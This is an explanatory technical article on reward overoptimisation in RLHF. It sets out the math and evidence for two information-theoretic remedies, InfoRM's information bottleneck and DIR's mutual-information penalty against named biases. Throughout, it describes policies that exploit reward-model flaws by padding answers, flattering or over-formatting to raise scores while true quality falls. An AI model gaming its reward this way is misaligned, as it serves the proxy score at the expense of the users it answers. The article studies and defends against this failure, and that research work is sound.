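# Information-theoretic regularisation of reward models against reward overoptimisation

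## What goes wrong when a policy is trained against a learned reward model?

Information-theoretic regularisation of reward models is a family of methods for training language models on human preferences. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to give a response a single score. Developers use the score to train a second network, the policy, which writes the responses. If this training goes on long enough, the policy tends to find bad responses that score well, a failure called reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. The methods try to prevent this by limiting the information about the text that the reward model's internal representation can carry. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps information that predicts the human choice and penalises all other information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in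 Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DIR, which penalises only information about a bias that the developer has named beforehand, such as a preference for long answers.

### From comparisons to a policy

Both proposals modify one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI converted these rankings into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and trained a reward model on the pairs. Finally, the SFT model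 became the policy, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored higher.

Comparing two answers takes an annotator less effort than grading one on a numerical scale, but a comparison contains no number for the reward model to copy. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, fills the gap. It takes the probability that people prefer response A to response B to depend only on the difference between their scores:

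P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The reward model's loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice that the annotator in fact made:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that A wins is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which tends to raise the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The absolute level of the scores has no meaning, since adding 10 to both doesn't change the loss.

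During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a second quantity from the score. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the SFT model. The policy then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − η ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the SFT model. For any two distributions p and q the definition is

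KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects q when the data come from p, compared with someone who expects p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as p puts more probability on outcomes that are rare under q. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In practice the penalty applies to each token (a word or a piece of one). If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the SFT model gave it 0.1, the log ratio is ln 5 ≈ 1.6, and with η = 0.02 the policy loses about 0.03 of reward on that token.

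Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to mitigate overoptimisation. Language models trained with reinforcement learning often produce nonsensical text without this penalty, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring overoptimisation requires measuring true quality at many points during training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these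 labels, then trained a policy to maximise the score from one of them, called the proxy reward. Because scoring responses with the gold model is inexpensive, they could track both rewards throughout training.

The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that for reinforcement learning one curve fits the gold reward well:

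R(d) = d (a − b ln d), with d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence of the policy from the SFT model, R is the gain in gold reward over that model, and a and b are fitted constants (α and β in the original). R peaks where its slope, a − b ln d − b, is zero, which gives d = e^(a/b − 1) and R = b·d. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a divergence of about 20 nats, where the gain is 0.90 standard deviations of gold scores. At 64 nats the gain falls to 0.67, and at about 148 nats the policy is no better than the SFT model.

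As the reward model grows, a hardly changes while b falls smoothly. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the peak gold score from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves it from a divergence of 20 nats to about 106. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, but it suggests that the cause lies in the reward model, which is the part that InfoRM and DIR change.

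One question from the experiment illustrates the individual results behind the averages. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the method was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With ten answers to choose from, a reward model of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also a network and makes errors, and the experiment cannot measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

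The same pattern has since appeared in quite different setups. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, when the win rate as judged by GPT-4 is used in place of the gold reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward comes from a written list of criteria, the gold score on a medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. However, optimising an inaccurate proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which scores every response wrongly but still ranks them all correctly. The damage depends on whether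 the proxy's errors favour the kind of response that optimisation moves the policy towards.

The KL penalty turned out to be a weaker remedy than its purpose suggests. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the SFT model, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. More generally, the penalty applies to every departure from the SFT model, good or bad, and does not correct errors in the score.

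### Right labels, wrong reasons

Those errors arise because reward functions can agree on the training pairs and disagree on what the policy will later write. If the better response in every training pair is also the longer one, a quality score and a word count rank every pair the same way, so the comparisons don't favour one over the other. A policy trained on the word count will learn to pad its responses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows formally that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, adding a constant to all scores for one prompt doesn't change the ranking of its answers.

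Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy can disagree widely. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. Accuracy on held-out pairs varied little across the 25. At the largest size, it was 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to select the best of 16 responses, their selections differed more than half the time. Reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the selected responses markedly lower scores than the model used to select them, and disagreement grew further after a policy was trained against one of the models with reinforcement learning.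 Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual check on a reward model, is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave under optimisation.

This failure is called reward misgeneralisation: the reward model learns from correct labels but bases its score on the wrong properties of the text. A property that correlates with the labels but isn't what people value is a spurious feature. Length is the standard example. Li and colleagues explain that annotators are told to choose the more informative answer, and informative answers are usually longer. Length is therefore a fair sign of quality in the training data. A policy can break this correlation by adding words without adding information. Flattering tone and elaborate formatting can affect the score in the same way, and researchers have reported all three biases in reward models.

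Label noise is a different problem. It arises when annotators slip, or when two answers are so close that the choice is nearly random. Such errors are common: Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, although some disagreement of this kind reflects real differences of taste. What sets noise apart is its effect on the policy. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each unit of proxy reward then brings, on average, a gain in gold reward of

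Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward. Noise of this simple kind can flatten the gold reward curve but cannot make it fall. The labels in their experiment contained no noise, since the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, yet the gold reward still declined. They attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving beyond the range of responses on which the reward model was trained.

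More data also affects the two problems differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward each could achieve, using best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of reinforcement learning. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. More comparisons average out random errors but not a correlation between length and preference, because every new batch of pairs from the same source repeats it. Similarly, the analysis in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging the scores of several reward models removes errors the models make independently but retains a bias they share.

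### How much a feature says about a label

Restricting what a reward model can use requires a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Information theory builds that measure from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Let Y be the label of a pair, that is, whether the first or the second response won. If each wins half the time, the entropy is exactly 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A label that always came out the same would have an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of another variable X reduces the uncertainty on average:

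I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. An equivalent definition is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(x, y) and the product p(x)p(y), which is the distribution the pair would have if the two variables were unrelated. Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information picks up dependence of any form, linear or otherwise.

Now let X say which response is longer, and suppose that the rule "the longer response wins" is right for 70% of pairs, whichever of the two is the longer. Before the lengths are known, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are 70 to 30, and the remaining entropy is

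−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The mutual information is the difference, about 0.12 bits. A rule that is right 70% of the time therefore removes only about an eighth of the uncertainty, while one that is right 90% of the time would remove a little over half.

The 0.12 bits are also the amount by which length alone can reduce the average Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model that gives every response the same score has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A model given only which response is longer minimises its loss by scoring the longer one higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, which brings the average down to 0.61 nats. The reduction of 0.08 nats equals 0.12 bits. Ordinary training therefore favours using length as long as the network has no better feature that accounts for those pairs. The figure would be the same if annotators actually valued long answers, because mutual information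 depends only on how often length and preference coincide.

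## How does an information bottleneck work inside a reward model?

An information bottleneck penalises all the information the representation carries about the text, so a feature such as length stays only if it helps predict the human choice enough to outweigh its penalty.

### Compression guided by a second variable

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced a way to compress a signal when nobody can specify in advance which of its details matter. Standard lossy compression needs a distortion function, a formula for how bad each kind of error is. For speech, the right formula would depend on how the brain processes sound, which researchers only partly understand. The information bottleneck instead uses a second variable to define what is relevant. If that variable is a transcript, the compressed recording should keep the words but can lose the speaker's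 voice. Choosing the speaker's identity instead would make the voice relevant and most of the words irrelevant.

Write X for the signal, S for its compressed version and Y for the variable that defines relevance. The method looks for the rule, possibly a random one, that turns X into S and minimises

I(X; S) − λ I(S; Y)

I(X; S) measures how much the compressed version S reveals about the signal X, and I(S; Y) measures how much S helps to predict Y. With λ = 0, the best rule maps every signal to the same point. As λ grows, S becomes more detailed. InfoRM instead puts its weight β on the compression term, I(X; S), so β corresponds to 1/λ and a higher β means stronger compression.

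S is produced from X alone, so it cannot contain more information about Y than X does. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, explains that this rule, the data-processing inequality, implies a trade-off between compression and prediction. In the exact solution, the probability of assigning a signal x to a compressed value s falls exponentially with the KL divergence between the predictions that x and s give for Y. Signals that lead to the same prediction are therefore compressed in the same way, and their other differences are discarded. For a reward model, these would be texts with the same chance of winning a comparison.

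Tishby and colleagues also give an iterative algorithm for finding a solution, but it requires the joint probabilities of all signals and labels, which makes it infeasible for anything as varied as text. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer, Dillon and Murphy, 2016) made the principle usable in neural networks by replacing the two information terms with bounds that gradient descent can optimise. Miao and colleagues build InfoRM on these bounds.

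### From the objective to a loss

In InfoRM, X is the text, consisting of a prompt and a response, S is a vector computed from it, and Y is the human ranking. Miao and colleagues set out to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

The conditional mutual information I(X; S | Y) is the information S contains about the text X beyond what the label Y provides. If S contained only the label, this term would be zero. Neither term can be used directly as a training loss, because both require averages over all possible texts.

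The derivation begins by replacing the conditional term with a simpler one. The network computes S from the text without access to the label, so for a given text the label adds no information about S. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(X; S | Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(X; S) is at least as large as I(X; S | Y). Replacing I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S) in the penalty therefore cannot raise the objective, so maximising the new objective maximises a lower bound on the original.

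This replacement changes little. Substituting the equation into the original objective gives (1 + β) I(S; Y) − β I(X; S). Dividing by 1 + β gives the simpler objective with β/(1 + β) in place of β, or 0.091 when β = 0.1. Penalising only the information that is irrelevant to the preference is therefore equivalent to penalising all information slightly less.

The prediction term I(S; Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y|S). The entropy H(Y) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The remaining entropy H(Y|S) is the average of −ln p(y|s), where p(y|s) is the true probability of the label given the representation. Nobody knows this probability, but any other predictor q(y|s) has an average loss that is at least as high, and the excess is the KL divergence between the two. This gives a lower bound:

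I(S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of ln q(y|s)

InfoRM uses the Bradley-Terry model as the predictor q, so the average of ln q(y|s) is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. If the first and second responses in a pair each win half the time, H(Y) is about 0.69 nats. If the reward model's average loss on new pairs is 0.55 nats, its representation contains at least 0.14 nats of information about the label.

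The compression term needs an upper bound, since it enters with a minus sign. I(X; S) is the average KL divergence of p(s|x), the distribution of the representation for one text, from p(s), its distribution over all texts. The second distribution is again unknown, and the derivation replaces it with a fixed one, r(s), called the prior. Tishby and colleagues cite a lemma that p(s) is the choice that makes the average divergence smallest, so any other choice can only overstate the information:

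I(X; S) ≤ average of KL( p(s|x) ‖ r(s) )

The overstatement equals KL( p(s) ‖ r(s) ), the mismatch between the overall distribution of representations and the prior. The penalty therefore limits information and also pulls this distribution towards the prior. Miao and colleagues choose a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and later use the resulting distribution of representations to look for outliers.

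A training pair contains two responses, each with its own representation, and the KL terms for the two add up. The loss for one pair becomes

loss = −ln σ( g(s_preferred) − g(s_rejected) ) + β ( KL_preferred + KL_rejected )

where g is a small network that turns a representation into a score, and each KL is the divergence of that response's distribution from the prior. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, computed from noisy representations.

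### Means, spreads and noise

A standard reward model starts from the SFT model and adds one linear layer, which turns the network's final hidden state into a score. InfoRM puts a narrow passage between the hidden state and the score. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A linear layer maps them to 2K numbers, where K is the size of the latent space. Half of these are means, written μ, and half are standard deviations, written τ. InfoRM then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for each dimension and computes

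s = μ + τ ε

The network g, a small multilayer perceptron, takes the K noisy values as input and outputs the score. Writing the sample in this form, known as the reparameterisation trick, keeps s a smooth function of μ and τ, so gradient descent can adjust both. Miao and colleagues draw an independent noise vector for each response, preferred or rejected.

The noise limits how much the score can depend on the text. If two texts have means of 0.4 and 0.5 in some dimension and a standard deviation of 0.5, their samples overlap almost completely, and g can hardly distinguish them in that dimension. Training could make the noise negligible by shrinking the standard deviations or moving the means far apart, but the KL term penalises both.

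Miao and colleagues tried latent spaces of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions, with β set to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. They trained each reward model for one pass over the preference data to prevent overfitting. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trying 128 and 256 dimensions with the same three values of β. A β of 0.1 worked best in both papers.

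The papers don't make clear whether the noise stays on when the reward model scores the policy's responses. Both define the reward as g(μ + τε), which includes the noise, but the pseudocode uses the same step to extract the representation for training and for scoring, without specifying whether that step samples or returns the mean. The formula for the distance measure that Miao and colleagues add during reinforcement learning contains no noise.

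Leaving the noise on would give the same response a different score each time, but turning it off removes the formal limit on information, because a mean can carry distinctions much finer than τ. The choice may matter less in practice, because reinforcement learning averages over many responses, so the policy would still learn whatever raises the average of a noisy score. The noise would slow the policy in learning to exploit a flaw in the score, but would not prevent it indefinitely.

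### The cost of one dimension

The noise in each dimension is independent of the rest, so the KL divergence for a response is a sum over dimensions. One dimension costs

KL = ½ ( μ² + τ² − 1 − ln τ² )

A dimension with μ = 0 and τ = 1 matches the prior exactly, so it adds no penalty. It also carries no information about the text, since its samples have the same distribution as they would without any text. A nonzero mean adds ½μ² to the penalty, and the other terms increase it when the standard deviation differs from 1.

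A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a KL penalty of about 0.82 nats, of which 0.5 comes from the mean and ½(0.25 − 1 + 1.39) ≈ 0.32 from the reduced noise. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.082 to the loss. Keeping the dimension at these values therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves the log-likelihood of the human choice by more than 0.082, which is equivalent to raising the predicted probability of that choice from 0.70 to about 0.76. If the dimension adds the same penalty for the other response in the pair, the required improvement doubles, because each pair has only one label.

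Doubling the mean to 2 raises the KL penalty from 0.82 to 2.32 nats. Making the encoding more precise, by keeping the mean at 1 and reducing the standard deviation to 0.1, raises the penalty almost as much, to 2.31 nats.

A reward model that gives every response the same score and leaves every dimension at the prior has no penalty and a loss of 0.69 nats per pair. Successful training must reach a total loss at least this low, so the penalty β(KL_preferred + KL_rejected) cannot average more than 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1, the combined KL divergence of the two responses can therefore average at most 6.9 nats, or about 3.5 nats (5 bits) each. That is enough for about four dimensions like the one in the example.

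Real labels are too noisy for the Bradley-Terry loss to approach zero, so the practical limit on the KL divergence is lower. If the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, the gain of 0.17 nats offsets a combined KL divergence of at most 1.7 nats, or roughly one such dimension for each response. At this compression strength, most dimensions of a 128-dimensional latent space must stay close to pure noise for most texts.

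### What happens as β rises

Raising β increases the noise first in the dimensions where accuracy matters least. Suppose that noise with variance τ² in some dimension raises the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.15τ², and hold the rest of the network fixed. The standard deviation that minimises the total loss then satisfies

τ² = β / (β + 0.3)

At β = 0.1 this gives τ = 0.5, as in the example above. If the score is less sensitive to a dimension, that dimension's constant is below 0.3 and its noise grows sooner.

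Features weaken gradually in the same way. In the earlier case where the longer response wins 70% of the time, suppose every pair has one long and one short response. The model could encode length in a dimension with mean 1 for long responses, mean −1 for short ones and a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.164 to the loss for each pair, but knowing the length can lower the prediction loss by at most 0.08 nats, so the total loss is lower without this encoding.

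A weaker encoding of length lowers the total loss. With means of 0.3 and −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, the KL term is 0.045 nats per response, and the weighted penalty for the pair is 0.009. The noise hides most of the difference between long and short responses, but the remaining signal lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by about 0.012, which is more than the penalty. The representation therefore still encodes length, but more weakly.

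Suppose one response in each pair has a property that the other lacks, and this property identifies the winner with probability p. At most a fraction (2p − 1)² of the information a representation carries about the property is also information about the label. If the penalty weight β is larger than this fraction, encoding the property by itself, however faintly, adds more to the penalty than it adds in information about the label. The threshold is 0.16 for a property that identifies the winner 70% of the time and 0.64 for one that does so 90% of the time.

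The table shows the effect of the three values of β that Miao and colleagues tried. The second column uses the sensitivity assumed above. The last column gives the accuracy below which a property of this kind disappears when it is the only feature available.

| β | Standard deviation in the example dimension | Maximum average KL per response | Accuracy needed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 347 nats (500 bits) | 51.6% |
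| 0.01 | 0.18 | 35 nats (50 bits) | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.5 nats (5 bits) | 66% |

At the two lower values, the bottleneck removes little that a reward model could use. A property that predicts the label correctly only 55% of the time is already a weak guide, and 50 bits can distinguish about a quadrillion texts. The limit becomes tight only around 0.1.

At β = 1 the representation collapses. By the data-processing inequality, I(S; Y) cannot exceed I(X; S), so the penalty is at least as large as any possible gain in prediction. The network therefore does best by setting every mean to 0 and every standard deviation to 1. Its representations are then noise, its scores are unrelated to the text, and its loss is 0.69 nats. In practice, useful features will disappear well before this point, since no property of a response predicts human choices perfectly. Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 over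 higher values to avoid discarding information relevant to the preference.

### No term for spurious features

The loss depends on two texts and a label recording which one the annotator preferred. Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM as filtering out information that is irrelevant to human preferences, with length as their main example. But under this loss, information is irrelevant only if it doesn't help predict the label, and length often does help. As with the speech recording, relevance is defined by a particular variable, in this case the annotator's choice, including any biases or accidents that influenced it.

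Suppose that factual accuracy and a flattering tone each identify the preferred response 70% of the time and are equally easy to encode. Swapping them would leave every term in the loss unchanged, so the bottleneck has no basis for keeping accuracy and dropping flattery. It can even favour flattery. Considered alone at β = 0.1, a real virtue that identifies the preferred response only 60% of the time would be dropped, while flattery that does so 75% of the time would be kept. Compression favours real features over spurious ones only if the real ones predict more of the choices or take less information to encode, and the derivation guarantees neither.

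The penalty also applies only to the texts in the preference data. Once reinforcement learning begins, the reward model no longer changes, and neither the KL term nor the budget applies to the responses that the policy writes. In the faint encoding of length, with means of 0.3 and −0.3, the best linear score rises by about 0.2 for each unit of the latent value, so ordinary long and short answers differ by only 0.12. If extreme padding could push the mean to 5, that response would score 1.0 above the average answer, for a predicted win rate of 73%. Compression reduces how much the score rises with the latent value, but it doesn't limit how large the policy can make that value.

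## How can a mutual-information penalty remove a named bias?

Unlike the bottleneck, DIR penalises information about one bias attribute, which the developer labels for every training pair. Li and colleagues prefer this to general compression because compression does not explicitly constrain the bias.

### From the prediction to the hidden states

Write T for a prompt with its two responses, Ŷ for the reward model's prediction of which response wins, and b for the bias attribute. DIR aims to maximise

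I(Ŷ; T) − λ I(Ŷ; b)

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. For the first term, Li and colleagues put the human label in place of the prediction. The lower bound that InfoRM uses for its prediction term then applies, and maximising it amounts to minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The second term needs more work. A reward model computes its prediction from the final hidden states of the two responses, written H. It computes H from the text, and the text determines b, so by the data-processing inequality

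I(Ŷ; b) ≤ I(H; b)

Removing length from the hidden states therefore also removes it from the prediction. This removes more than the objective requires, because the penalty still applies when the hidden states encode length in a direction that the score ignores, even though the prediction is already unbiased in that case.

Nobody knows the distribution of the hidden states, so I(H; b) also needs a bound. DIR uses the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB), which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2020. It relies on a classifier q(b|H), a small network that predicts the bias attribute from the hidden states. For a batch of training pairs,

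CLUB = average of ln q(bᵢ|Hᵢ) − average of ln q(bⱼ|Hᵢ)

The first average matches each pair's hidden states with that pair's own label, and the second matches them with the labels of all pairs in the batch. If the hidden states reveal which response is longer, the classifier gives a high probability to the true labels and a low probability to many of the mismatched labels, so CLUB is large. If the hidden states reveal nothing about which response is longer, the two averages are equal and CLUB is zero.

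This is an upper bound on the mutual information when q equals the true conditional probability p(b|H). The mutual information is the average of ln p(b|H) minus the average of ln p(b). The overall probability p(b) is the average of p(b|H) over all hidden states, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Replacing the average of ln p(b) with the average of ln p(b|H) over unrelated pairs of b and H therefore subtracts the same amount or less, so the result is at least as large as the mutual information.

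For example, suppose the two labels are equally common, and the classifier always gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. The first average is −0.33 and the second is −1.20, so CLUB is about 0.88 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.37. If the probability and accuracy both fall to 60%, CLUB is 0.04 nats and the true value is 0.02. At 50%, both are zero. The bound is loose, but reducing it to zero removes the information.

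That holds only while the classifier is accurate. A classifier that assigns both labels a probability of 0.5 for every input produces a CLUB of zero, even if the hidden states reveal length perfectly. The appendix to the DIR paper presents the bound as valid for any classifier, which is too strong. In practice, a reward model can lower the penalty either by removing length information from its hidden states or by encoding it in a form that the classifier cannot detect.

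### Training two networks in turn

DIR therefore retrains the classifier throughout. For each batch, the reward model computes the hidden states, and the classifier takes one or more steps to minimise

classifier loss = −average of ln q(bᵢ|Hᵢ)

The classifier then stays fixed while the reward model takes a step to minimise

reward model loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · CLUB

The classifier learns to predict response length from the reward model's hidden states, while the reward model learns hidden states that prevent the classifier from doing so. The classifier has only two layers and a learning rate 500 times that of the reward model, which helps it keep up with changes in the hidden states. Developers need the classifier only during training, so the finished reward model scores responses in the usual way. Training took 67 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 50 for a standard reward model.

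Published versions of the paper contain sign errors in these formulas. The December 2025 version omits the minus sign from the classifier loss, so gradient descent would make the classifier worse. A later version corrects this but adds a minus sign before the CLUB term, which would make the reward model encode more of the bias. The formulas above use the signs that the derivation requires.

### Why the label says only which response is longer

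For length bias, Li and colleagues use a relative bias attribute b, which is 1 if the preferred response is the longer of the two and 0 otherwise. They found the more obvious attribute, the number of tokens in each response, very hard to predict from a hidden state, and a poor classifier makes the bound unreliable. A relative attribute also suits other biases, such as which response contains flattery, and it fits the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between two scores matters.

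Earlier methods penalised the Pearson correlation between reward and length. Li and colleagues argue that mutual information is better because it also covers non-linear dependence, but a yes-or-no label for which response is longer discards most of the ways in which a dependence can be non-linear. If a reward model favours answers of about 300 words over both shorter and longer ones, its score may not indicate which response in a pair is longer, and the penalty would miss this preference.

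The classifier's input is also relative. It is the preferred response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. If the score comes from a single linear layer, as is standard, the gap between two scores depends only on this difference, so the data-processing step remains valid. The difference is half the size of the two hidden states joined end to end, and using it instead raised accuracy on the difficult chat questions of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, from 78.9% to 83.6%, with small changes in most other categories.

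The order of subtraction matters more than the paper suggests. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the time because long answers in the data really are better. Under the objective as Li and colleagues write it, the prediction must be independent of length. The reward model would then have to favour the shorter response in half of all pairs, so it could be right on at most 80% of them. The implementation is less strict. It always subtracts the loser from the winner, so the classifier only has to determine whether the winner was the longer response. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly, by the same margin, could give the classifier no information about this. A reward model that relied on length would give the answer away, because its score gap would be positive when the winner was longer and negative when it was shorter.

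The penalty also discourages the model from representing legitimate features that correlate with length. A winner with more detail than the loser is usually longer too, so a representation of detail helps the classifier. The penalty applies to detail and padding alike, and only the Bradley-Terry loss favours keeping detail.

### How much of the length effect disappears

Li and colleagues tested DIR on length bias by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a reward model on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. They then measured the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers written in several styles. The correlation was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores explained by a linear relationship with length, fell from about 28%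 to 22%, so DIR weakened the link between length and score but left most of it in place.

The source of the original correlation is unclear. In the Skywork data, the preferred responses are on average shorter than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707 with the prompt included. Li and colleagues conclude that training with the Bradley-Terry objective produces a preference for longer responses even without such a pattern in the labels. The starting model had already been through preference training, so it might equally have had this tendency from the start. Either way, DIR's penalty discourages any use of length on the training pairs, including a preference for short answers.

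RM-Bench groups its pairs by style. The incorrect answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in the hard pairs, the correct answer is in the easy pairs, and the styles match in the normal pairs. Strengthening the penalty from λ = 1 to λ = 10 raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% and lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to closer attention to content. However, accuracy fell slightly on the normal pairs, from 73.6% to 71.3%, and these pairs test that explanation most directly. The results look more like a weaker preference for elaborate answers, which would raise accuracy on the hard pairs and lower it on the easy ones. Accuracy on RewardBench also fell substantially at λ = 10, and Li and colleagues chose λ = 1 for their main experiments.

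An informal replication gives some support to the accuracy figures. SilverStRock released *DIR Llama-3.1-8B Reward Model*, a checkpoint trained with the same base model, data and penalty weight. Its total accuracy on RM-Bench is about 68.5%, compared with the 69.35% that Li and colleagues reported.

### Results after reinforcement learning

Even a modest change in the reward model could affect a policy optimised against it. Li and colleagues trained two policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For the policy initialised from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average score was 62.8 before PPO, 63.3 after PPO with a standard Skywork reward model and 66.2 after PPO with DIR. For the policy initialised from a Llama 3 model with only supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding scores were 55.7, 56.9 and 59.3.

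About three quarters of the first policy's average gain over the starting model came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 0.9 points. The TriviaQA score also rose to 49.0 with the standard reward model, so much of that improvement had little to do with removing length bias. The advantage over the standard reward model was spread more widely, with gains of about eight points each on instruction following and reading comprehension.

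A Qwen3 model judged answers to ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions. The policy trained with DIR had a win rate of 54.3% against the baseline and 41.9% against a stronger model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, about 10% fewer than the baseline's 754. The judge's instructions list concision among the criteria, so shorter answers may explain part of the higher win rate.

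AlpacaEval, another judged comparison, also estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Against a GPT-4 model, DIR's raw win rate was 31.3%, compared with 29.4% for the policy trained on the Skywork reward model. After the correction for length, the rates were 19.7% and 13.2%, which is better evidence that the answers improved in ways other than length.

The penalty also works without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues added it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy itself on preference pairs. The Llama 3.1 policy's ArenaHard win rate against its starting model rose from 44.1% to 49.1%.

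None of these tests shows a gold reward rising and then falling. They compare the policies at the end of training, after one pass over the prompts. The comparisons show that DIR produced a better policy at that point, but not whether it delays or prevents overoptimisation under longer training. Li and colleagues also report that the policy reached a higher reward with DIR than with other reward models, but this is weak evidence because scores from different reward models have no common scale.

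### Biases planted in the data

Length is easy to count, but nobody knows how much of its correlation with preference is legitimate. Li and colleagues created the flattery and formatting biases themselves, so they knew exactly what the penalty should remove.

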